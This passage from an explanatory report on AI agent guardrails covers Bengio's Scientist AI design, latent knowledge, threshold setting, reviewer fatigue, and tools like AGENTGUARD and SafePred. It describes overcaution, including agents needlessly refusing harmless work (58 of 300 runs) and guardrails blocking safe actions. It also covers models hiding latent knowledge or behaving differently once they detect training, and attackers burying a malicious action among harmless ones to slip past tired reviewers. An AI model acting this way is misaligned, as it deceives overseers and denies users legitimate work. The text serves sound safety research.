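The guardrail therefore has to block the first attempt to tamper, while "lost" is still in the plausible set. Suppose the agent proposes to switch off the script to save computing time. Under "lost", tampering with the log counts as harm, and the probability of harm from this action is 90%. Under "logged", it is 0.1%. Even if "lost" has a posterior of only 0.1%, a guardrail that uses the highest plausible risk would put the risk at 90% and block the action. Averaging over both theories gives about 0.2%, so the action would be allowed if C is 1%.

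This covers only failures that start with a proposed action. A full disk can also stop the script, and then the guardrail has no action to block. The company could have somebody periodically compare the log with the actual files and correct the missing entries, which would restore evidence for "lost". Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a trustworthy source of information about harm to future work.

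### What a model knows and what people would believe

The broken log is one case of a wider problem, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called *eliciting latent knowledge* in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. The task is to get a model's answers to reflect what it has inferred, even where people can't check those answers.

Suppose employees train a predictor by asking whether past deletions did harm and rewarding answers that match their own conclusions. The predictor could learn to report whether files were lost, or to report what the employees would conclude. Both earn the same reward when the employees are right, but when the employees overlook a loss, only reporting what they would conclude is rewarded. Training therefore favors the wrong behavior on harm that people don't notice, which is where they most need a guardrail. The predictor may still have detected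 the loss, because that helps it predict other things, such as next week's customer complaints. This knowledge would be latent, meaning that it is in the model's internal activity but not in its answers.

Current models seem to act on roughly the same estimates they report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single hidden belief from each model's answers to questions about probability, then used it to predict decisions the researchers had held back. For highly capable models, the inferred belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those decisions. This is encouraging for a guardrail that relies on stated probabilities, but a model that both reported and acted on what people would believe could do just as well on the test.

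In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that a predictor trained his way may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. Whether it is enough depends on the probability of harm that the predictor reports when it withholds something. Suppose it has detected a link in the folder, and the evidence supports a probability of 80%. If it reports 30%, the guardrail still blocks the deletion, but if it reports the base rate of one in 100,000, the guardrail allows it.

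*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, separates these cases with its definition of a confident falsehood. Bengio and colleagues choose a margin ρ and count an answer as a failure if it is below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or if it makes the matching mistake near 100%. With ρ at 2% and C at 1%, an answer fails at the low end if the guardrail allows the action even though the posterior puts its risk above 2%, unless the answer is exactly 1%. In the example, answering with the base rate is therefore a failure, but answering 30% isn't. The proof that such failures become rare applies to the questions the predictor typically receives in use, so an agent that searches for exceptions can still find some.

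### Recording who said what

The 2026 design is meant to prevent a predictor from learning to repeat what people say. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, which contains lies and flattery as well as facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text about undesirable behavior become more likely to behave that way.

In the Scientist AI, a preparatory step called *contextualization* rewrites the training text as statements that are definitely true. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems become statements of fact. Everything else becomes a record of who said it and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s², so the data would record that the society claimed this in 2025. The claim that the Earth accelerates upward is a separate statement,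 and the predictor has to judge from all the evidence whether it is true.

Whenever a record reports that someone made a claim, the Explainer has to include "the claim is true" among the possible reasons they made it. This trains the predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in fields where the data contain hardly any measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than a catalog of who said what, because a single fact about a chemical compound can account for what many unconnected people have written about it.

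They present this as an assumption to test. It looks weakest where many people share a mistake. If everyone at the company believes the backups work, that belief explains their emails as well as working backups would. The predictor then needs other evidence, such as the result of trying to restore a file.

For a guardrail, the main benefit is that the agent's own statements become evidence to weigh. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test folder contains links, and the agent writes "this folder holds only copies". Suppose also that it writes this 95% of the time when the statement is true, and 60% of the time when the folder contains links, because it often doesn't look. By Bayes' rule the chance of links falls to

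0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

A predictor that treated the note as fact would put the chance at zero. The instructions in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests included the false statement "you have no internet access". Contextualization would also have recorded that statement as a claim by whoever wrote the instructions.

The method could fail on the incident log, which counts as fact because a program produced it. Contextualization might turn a clean log into "no files were lost last night". The mathematics assumes that every recorded observation is true, so the predictor would have to accept that statement even if the script was broken and had missed a loss. Writing "the script reported no losses" instead would let the predictor account for the possibility of a broken script. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve, but they don't supply an algorithm for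 it, and they expect occasional errors.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

The other main part of the design is the training objective. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and the training loss, which measures its errors, is zero only if all its answers match the posterior. The loss never depends on what happens in the world after the predictor answers. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*.

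LawZero gives the example of a soccer player on Brazil's World Cup team who wants to forecast the results accurately. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. A guardrail scored on its accuracy in use could similarly block every action that is hard to judge. Nobody observes what a blocked action would have done, so only the easy cases would count toward its score.

Consequence-invariance rules out some practices that a company might not think of as training. Suppose the company tries ten versions of a predictor for a month each and keeps the one that employees complain about least. Employees complain when the guardrail blocks their work, so the company has selected for low estimates of harm. Keeping the version with the fewest recorded incidents also breaks the rule, since a version can score well by approving actions whose harm goes unrecorded.

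The company may add last month's incidents to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations, but it must not use deployment results to decide which future predictors to keep. This rule would be hard to follow, because most companies would want to scrap a predictor after a serious incident.

The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers, and to do this safely it must treat a released answer as an action, not as evidence about the past. Suppose that actions rated at 0.1% have rarely done harm. When forecasting the effects of releasing a 0.1% rating, a predictor might infer that the folder is probably harmless, since actions with that rating usually are. Any low rating would then count as evidence for itself. The design prevents this by letting a released rating change only the predictor's forecasts about the future. The rating can change the predicted chance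 that the deletion runs, but not the predicted chance that the folder already contains a link.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal test of whether a predictor favors some outcomes. The predictor passes if its answers stay the same when one swaps future events that the prior treats as equivalent. In their example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct once published, so the predictor can be accurate and still influence which way the marker moves.

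To move the marker to +5, a predictor would forecast a more than 50% chance of a step to the right at every position below 5, including −3 and +3. Swapping left and right turns −3 into +3, so a consequence-invariant predictor that favors a step to the right at −3 must favor a step to the left at +3 by the same amount. It therefore can't keep pushing the marker toward +5. But it can steer the marker toward zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyze.

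The exact posterior passes this test, but a partly trained predictor probably doesn't, because its errors are rarely symmetrical. The design therefore requires only the training process to be consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this property is difficult to certify by observing behavior, but they think developers could build it into the training objective from the start.

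### The chance of a dangerous predictor

With unlimited computing power, training would continue until the predictor matched the posterior. Real training stops earlier, so the predictor could have errors that happen to serve a harmful plan. Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability of such errors.

The theorem calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would exceed A_safe, the limit on the total rise in the log-odds of H. It then sorts all possible predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same training loss. For every step of training,

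P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band, among random predictors before training. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Both figures are invented, and nobody can currently compute either quantity directly for a real predictor.

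An example with three loss bands shows why the theorem holds:

| Loss band | Share of training runs now in the band | Dangerous share before training | Largest dangerous share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in a billion | 1,000 in a billion |
| Middle | 60% | 0.4 in a billion | 400 in a billion |
| Low | 30% | 0.1 in a billion | 100 in a billion |

The chance that a run has produced a dangerous predictor is at most 370 in a billion, the average of the last column weighted by the share of runs in each band. This is below the theorem's limit of 1,000 in a billion because an average can't exceed its largest entry. Training lowers the loss, so the comparison is made within each band to test whether training favors dangerous predictors among equally accurate ones.

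Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" if one assumes that C_bad exists. The case for safety therefore depends on their reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that distinguishes dangerous predictors from others with the same loss. Training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident if danger correlates with something that affects training, such as the size of the training updates. They suggest checking whether such quantities can identify dangerous predictors within a band, because C_bad may be large if so.

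### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. An appendix makes the argument more precise. In its simplest version, the errors of equally accurate predictors are spread at random over all the questions they might receive, and m of these errors matter for the harm. A dangerous predictor has to concentrate its errors on those m questions. If m is a tiny fraction of all the questions, and the critical questions must receive k times their average share of the total squared error, the formula reduces to approximately

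dangerous share ≤ exp[−(m/2) × (k ln k − k + 1)].

With m at 100, this gives:

| Concentration needed (k) | Upper limit on the dangerous share |
|---|---|
| 2 times the average | 4 in a billion |
| 5 times | about 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| 10 times | about 10⁻³⁰⁵ |

The result doesn't depend on the total number of questions, so having many possible questions doesn't by itself make dangerous predictors rare. They are rare if m is large and the required errors are much bigger than the predictor's usual ones. Bengio and colleagues expect the effect of training to grow at most exponentially with m too. Training that favored dangerous predictors by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, would cancel the protection at twice the average concentration but would hardly matter at ten times the average.

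The formula also assumes that the m errors are independent, but a single misunderstanding can cause all of them. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 in some loss band treats links as ordinary folders and so misjudges all 100 critical deletions. R_shell is then at least 0.001, and with C_bad at 1,000 the theorem gives a limit of 100%. In the formula, the effective value of m falls from 100 to 1, which raises the limit at ten times the average from 10⁻³⁰⁵ to about one in 1,000.

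This seems the most serious weakness in the argument, because neural networks reuse what they learn and language models' errors are often correlated. LawZero's announcement excludes one-off honest mistakes from the theorem's scope, but an honest misunderstanding that affects 100 answers is not a one-off. If the misunderstanding's effects are large enough, the predictor counts as dangerous under the definition, even if it has no goal.

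Bengio and colleagues reply that training would penalize a systematic misunderstanding because it would conflict with paraphrases of the same statement and with related facts. But a consistent misreading can pass the paraphrase tests, and it can also persist through training unless the data include enough cases in which links and ordinary folders behaved differently. The design requires developers to devote a minimum share of training to questions about harm. A larger share would penalize errors on those questions more heavily, but it wouldn't add evidence missing from the data.

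### How someone could prove the argument wrong

The paper proposes a way to refute a claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. If they found many, the claim would be false.

Finding no dangerous predictor would prove much less. By the calculation for miss rates, 3,000 randomly chosen runs without a dangerous predictor would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 produces one. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs. Even these runs would measure how often training produces dangerous predictors, not R_shell, which also covers accurate predictors that arise without training. A random starting point would almost never produce an accurate predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical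 physics that estimate how common such rare states are.

Researchers would also have to define which predictors are dangerous, and that definition depends on the exact posterior. They could reasonably start with a small artificial world like the exploding bandit, where a computer can calculate the posterior. They could train thousands of small networks there and count how many underestimate the risk of the same arms. This would show how often one underlying error causes many others, though larger networks might behave differently.

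The paper also gives a weaker result that doesn't involve C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As the predictor approaches the posterior, the risk of deploying the predictor approaches the risk of deploying the posterior. This result gives no guarantee for any finite amount of training.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem and the weaker result both measure danger by the posterior's own probabilities. If the posterior has converged on the link-blind theory, a predictor that reports the posterior's 0.1% probability of harm for a disastrous deletion is honest and counts as safe.

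Both results also require the posterior to be an adequate guardrail, meaning its own deployment stays within A_safe. If many small releases added up to more than A_safe allows, even a perfect copy of the posterior would be dangerous, and so would nearly all predictors close to it. R_shell would then be close to 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

A hostile user may look for questions that the predictor answers badly, and the theorem doesn't cover this kind of search. Contextualization gives some protection, because it turns a command to ignore earlier instructions into a record that somebody wrote those words. It doesn't protect against someone who corrupts the training data on a large scale or attacks the program that does the contextualizing. The theorem also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to steer the posterior toward harm.

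The predictor can be misused because it has no preferences about how people use its answers. LawZero says its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but doesn't make the predictor morally good either. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this answer leads to harm at 30%, so the surrounding software withholds the answer. Someone who ran the predictor without that software would get the 55% estimate.

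Latent knowledge remains a partial exception, because the predictor may have internal knowledge that no statement expresses, and the Explainer can't reveal it. The Explainer does have to put its reasons into words, so if the predictor relies on "the folder contains a link", an auditor can see that statement. If the Explainer gives a plausible explanation that doesn't support its answer, its probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalizes.

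Bengio and colleagues argue that they don't need to solve this problem completely, because a hidden goal would either show up in the explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and the theorem implies that such patterns are improbable. This argument is only as strong as the case that R_shell and C_bad are small. It also doesn't help with a single catastrophic action that the predictor moderately misjudges, because the argument for a small R_shell requires many errors or very large ones.

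A similar worry is that the posterior might include a theory in which a malicious agent produced the data. Bengio and colleagues answer that modeling such an agent is different from being one. If the evidence supported that theory, the posterior would also predict the agent's harmful acts, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

### Critics and experiments

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio summed up his approach as building honesty into AI and getting safety from it. The host, Rob Wiblin, reports that critics think the method would be less technically solid in practice and worry that it may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. The 2026 paper makes the cost harder to avoid, since it says developers should train the predictor from scratch on contextualized data rather than start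 from an existing language model. Bengio argues that this need not cost more than ordinary training and that developers could build the system in stages.

The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, which predates the theorem, argues that a Scientist AI would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. It also questions how an AI system could predict the world if it can't model itself. The 2026 design partly answers this by treating the predictor's released answers as events in the world whose effects the predictor can forecast. But the predictor may still be unable to model its own internal workings, where any latent knowledge would be.

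LawZero presented the 2026 argument as a formal case resting on assumptions that experiments had yet to test. Some of those experiments could start with existing models. Researchers could fine-tune a language model on contextualized data and compare it with an ordinary one. They could also ask the model about pairs of statements, such as "the backup worked" and "the administrator said that the backup worked", and check whether it answers the two differently when the administrator is unreliable.

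In an experiment that LawZero has reported, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that language models can recognize dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, and random noise added to their internal activity. They discuss whether this could let a model detect that it is in training, regardless of what the data contains. A model with a hidden goal could then answer honestly during training and differently afterward. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, but it gives developers a reason to test a guardrail under the internal conditions in which they will use it.

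## Setting the threshold and acting on a block

Even an honest predictor only returns a number, and somebody has to decide how high it may go before the guardrail blocks the action. Suppose a harm would cost L and a block costs B, counting delay, staff time and lost work. Running an action with a probability of harm p has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking it is cheaper when

p × L > B, which gives C = B / L.

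The 1% threshold on the file server therefore implies that losing live files is only 100 times as bad as a block. If a block costs $1 of somebody's time and the loss would cost $1 million, the threshold C should be one in a million.

Testing a predictor's calibration at that level is very hard. To show with 95% confidence that actions rated at one in a million are no riskier than that, a tester would need about 3 million of them, none harmful, by the same calculation as for miss rates. Suppose 100,000 of the company's 10 million actions get ratings close to the threshold. If those ratings are ten times too low, the actions will do harm about once on average, and there is a 37% chance that they do none.

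An error of that size changes the guardrail's decision for every action whose real risk is between one and ten in a million:

| Real risk | Expected loss if it runs | Cheaper choice | Decision after a tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in a million | $0.50 | Allow | Allow |
| 2 in a million | $2 | Block | Allow |
| 9 in a million | $9 | Block | Allow |
| 50 in a million | $50 | Block | Block |

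Each wrong decision here costs up to $9, the difference between a $10 expected loss and a $1 block. A tenfold overestimate costs at most $0.90 per action, because the $1 block prevents an expected loss of at least $0.10. If both errors are equally common, the developer should set C below B / L.

How far to lower C depends on what the estimate represents. Suppose the real risk is as likely to be above the estimate as below it, and the logarithm of the real risk follows a bell curve. The average risk, which the cost rule needs, is then higher than the estimate by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If a typical error is a factor of 3, the average is 1.8 times the estimate. If a typical error is a factor of 10, the average is 14 times the estimate, and C should fall to about one in 14 million. A predictor that averages over its theories already accounts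 for uncertainty about which theory is true, so lowering C for that reason would count the uncertainty twice. The averaging doesn't, however, account for a neural network's errors in approximating the posterior.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest a safety margin for those errors. If the estimates are very probably within a known distance of the posterior, the guardrail can allow only actions rated below C by at least that distance. If C is one in a million, the distance must also be less than one in a million. With a predictor accurate only to within 0.1 percentage points, the guardrail would have to block everything.

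### Who chooses the costs

Bengio and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to people, but different people bear different costs. If losing the files would cost the company $100,000 and its customers $900,000, a company that counts only its own loss will set C at one in 100,000, ten times too high. The company also pays for every block, which gives it another reason to set C high. These incentives are a good reason to let customers, or a regulator acting for them, cap C.

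People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled only 45 safe. Turan then set a penalty of 50 points for allowing an action that the guardrail should have blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm. The policy with the lowest penalty sent almost every action to a person.

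That result depends on the mix of actions as well as the penalties, since 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. If only one action in 100,000 were dangerous, then under the same penalties, allowing everything would lose at most 0.0005 points per action, and sending everything to a person would lose about 1. Having no guardrail would then be better than having one that always asks.

Letting users write their own rules may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people who wrote standing rules for an agent blocked fewer actions that overstepped its task than people who used either of two other designs, though only one of these differences was statistically reliable. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that ran under their rules. Many rules just told the agent to ask, which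 postponed the decision until a prompt appeared.

### When a wrong theory stops the work

A low C also makes it easier for a mistaken theory to halt an agent. Suppose one theory of the file server is that renaming a folder corrupts the search index half the time. The theory is false, but it fits all the data because nobody has renamed a folder yet. If its posterior is 10%, the predictor puts the risk of a rename at 5% or more, and a guardrail with C below 5% blocks the rename. The block also prevents the observation that would refute the theory.

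An employee can break the deadlock by renaming folders by hand. Each harmless rename halves the theory's odds, and after 16 of them the estimated risk is below one in a million. A theory that predicts harm from only one rename in 1,000 is harder to refute, because each harmless rename is almost as likely under that theory as under the truth. Starting from the same 10%, it takes about 4,700 harmless renames to bring the estimated risk below one in a million.

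Bengio and colleagues suggest a more systematic version, in which a mentor shows the agent harmless behavior. They take the idea from earlier work on agents that learn from rewards. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that collects theories, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fraction β of the posterior. The agent scores each plan by its expected reward under the theory in that set that is worst for the plan, then chooses the plan with the highest score.

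Before acting, the agent can hand the choice to the mentor. To decide whether to defer, it draws a theory of the world and a theory of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the loss of every backup. If a sufficiently simple program could recognize such an event, and β is close enough to 1, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to define the event for the agent, or even think of it beforehand.

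The proof uses the same kind of strange theory that makes a guardrail overcautious. For each event, one theory agrees with the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as this theory is in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers. If the mentor causes the event and rewards continue, that refutes the theory, and the agent is freer from then on.

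The chance that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β) / (c × w), where β is the share of the posterior that the set covers, w is the prior of the true theory, and c is the prior of the strange theory divided by w. If c and w are both 0.001, the set must cover more than 99.999995% of the posterior to keep this bound below 5%. The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent may wait for the mentor to try a useful new method.

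Cohen and Hutter assume realizability and a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster. They don't say how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor, and the agent requires too much computation to run unless its theories are very simple. Their results concern an agent that chooses its own actions, so they don't directly bound how many harmless proposals from another agent a guardrail would reject.

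### How often an agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In that worst case, the possible situations form a line divided into sections. One of two actions is safe in each section, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in any other section.

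For example, suppose an agent takes a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections, and can ask at most 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action in those sections has on average only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is over 99.99%.

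The outlook is better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then ask mainly when a situation is unlike any it has asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the total extra risk, compared with always following the mentor, and the rate of asking both fall to zero as the number of steps grows. But progress can be very slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving their upper limit on the extra risk takes at least 2 million times as many steps.

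*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards where some mistakes are permanent. Both results depend on a measure of similarity that reflects danger. Two commands to delete a folder can look almost identical even when only one folder contains links, so an agent using a poor measure could fail to ask for help when it should.

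### When refusing is the dangerous choice

The fallback has risks too, so the cost rule should compare it with the proposed action:

block if [P(H | run) − P(H | fallback)] × L > B.

The release limit in the Scientist AI design involves a similar comparison, but Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an output is the conservative option. They note that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a cautious default action.

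The file server is such a case. Resetting the stolen password left a 2% risk that the thief would still delete or leak something, so a guardrail with C at 1% blocked the reset. If the thief has a 60% chance of doing so without the reset, the block makes harm 30 times as likely. Stopping halfway through a job can also be dangerous, for example when an agent has shut down an old database but not yet started its replacement.

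If the fallback is to revise the plan, the agent can keep working, but it also gets more chances to find an action whose risk the predictor underestimates. Claude Code's "auto mode", which automatically checks each action, limits these chances. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), after a block the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve its actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that looking for another route is often useful but can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action's purpose rather than the particular permission.

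### Steering back to safety

Another fallback is a maneuver the guardrail has learned in advance. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent driving a car toward an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer can cause a crash. The solution comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft and robots within safe limits.

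The guardrail has to intervene while recovery is still possible. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. A monitor that only checks whether the car will hit something within the next second raises the alarm 20 meters from the obstacle, which is too late.

Pandya and colleagues therefore define a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, that becomes negative when the system fails. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the system does its best to avoid failure from then on:

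V = max over policies of (min over time of the margin).

If the car is 50 meters from a wall, V is 10 meters, because the car can stop with 10 meters to spare. At 30 meters, V is negative and a crash is unavoidable. The guardrail allows an action if V will still be at least zero afterward. Otherwise, a recovery policy takes over. Unlike a probabilistic shield, this guardrail can carry out the safe course of action itself.

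Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model by trial and error in simulators to act as both monitor and recovery policy. The model used text descriptions to steer a simulated car past obstacles, reaching the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failing in 18.8%. A controller with access to the exact positions succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting and with no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5%.

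For comparison, they trained a guardrail that predicts only whether the next step will fail, and stops the car if so. It had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails they compared because each block ended the simulation, which isn't possible with a real car. But the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, since the warnings usually came too late.

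In a shopping test, the agent had to get a cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. The new guardrail succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few for these differences to mean much.

The trained monitor overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy went on to fail. It also needs a simulator that reliably reports whether harm occurred, which few companies have for their own servers. Some harms can't be undone. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back leaked data, so the guardrail has to block the leak itself.

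### Harmless work lost to a guardrail

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured how much useful work a guardrail can prevent. Their guardrail gives a coding agent written rules, which they derived from 461 records of earlier failures. It doesn't estimate probabilities or intercept actions. Each rule covers when it applies, what not to do, what the exceptions are, and what to do instead. For example, if a test fails because of a bug, the agent should fix the bug and not weaken the test, unless the user asked for a change to the test.

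They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 100 programming tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

| Outcome, out of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one improper action | 207 | 80 |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 75 | 188 |
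| All feasible harmless work finished | 147 | 126 |
| Harmless work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0 | 58 |
| Complete success | 65 | 105 |

Three reviewers also judged how the rules had changed each run. They found that the rules made 129 runs safer and seven less safe. They also found that 55 runs lost harmless work because of the rules, including 29 of the runs that became safer. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue with the safe part of a task after a rule stops something.

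The reviewers could see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments. The planted problems also make the tradeoff between safety and unnecessary refusals look better than it would in ordinary use. When few tasks contain a problem, the rules can do little to improve safety, but the agent may still refuse harmless work.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

Asking a person is the most common fallback, but it works less well the more often the guardrail does it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

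Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. But even a 17% refusal rate is very low for a last line of defense.

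If a reviewer catches only a share r of the dangerous actions, asking prevents an expected loss of r × p × L, so the threshold for asking becomes

C = B / (r × L).

The threshold rises from one in a million to about seven in a million if r is 13.6%, and to 20 in a million if r is 5%. The developer can't treat r as fixed, because a lower C produces more prompts, which reduce r.

A guardrail that misses more dangerous actions can therefore prevent more harm if it also raises fewer false alarms. The company's guardrail, with 99% recall, flagged 99 of the 100 dangerous actions and raised about 100,000 false alarms. If its reviewers are always tired and catch 5% of the dangerous actions it flags, they stop about five. Suppose another guardrail flags only 80 of the 100 but raises just 1,000 false alarms. If its reviewers are less tired and catch 17% of the dangerous actions it flags, they stop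 about 14.

Turan simulated the same effect with a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to 20%. When the guardrail sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. Sending fewer actions worked better because the simulation assumes this fatigue, so the result doesn't show what share would work best with real people.

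An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guardrail asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions was enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it asked for approval of only 26%, the attack never worked until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

Many prompts also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to delete the test folder has this flaw if it doesn't mention the links. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action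 may not contain the information needed to judge it, for example when it completes a harmful series of steps.

Asking people fewer, more informative questions should help. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of single permission requests. They may reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they evidently read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major platforms are moving in this direction by letting people review plans in advance, edit proposed actions and see which ones are irreversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers, watching for changes in how often they approve, and barring people from approving work they benefit from. A company could also add known dangerous actions to the review queue, as Anthropic did, and use the share its reviewers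 catch as r when it sets C.

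## How predictive guardrails perform on current agents

Developers who want people to answer fewer approval prompts usually have a language model check the agent's actions. In a predictive guardrail, the model describes what a proposed action would lead to and compares that with written policies, which serve as the specification. It relies on what it learned in training and on the developer's prompt, whereas the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would weigh theories by their posterior probability.

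### How SafePred checks an action

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built *SafePred*, a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They describe an agent that needs a different version of Python to run a project and changes the system-wide copy. The project then runs, but services that depend on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only the immediate result would probably allow the change.

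Before the agent starts, a language model extracts rules from safety documents, merges duplicates, and adds a general rule that every action must serve the task. When the agent proposes an action, the predictor receives these rules, the task, the agent's plan, a text description of the screen, and up to seven earlier steps. In a single reply, it predicts what will change on the screen, describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, lists the rules the action would break, and suggests a safer alternative. It describes later effects only in general terms, such as "creates an obstacle that can't be undone", because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable.

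Ordinary code converts the list of broken rules into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. The score reflects how serious the predicted violations are, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% probability of harm.

In one case, the agent was about to enter the made-up password "password" to run a script as an administrator. The predictor warned that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and the agent waited for the user to type the real one.

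*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two related systems that change other parts of the design. JANUS trains forecasts and verdicts together to favor forecasts that lead to correct verdicts. SafeMCP also restricts which tools the agent can use.

### What SafePred prevented

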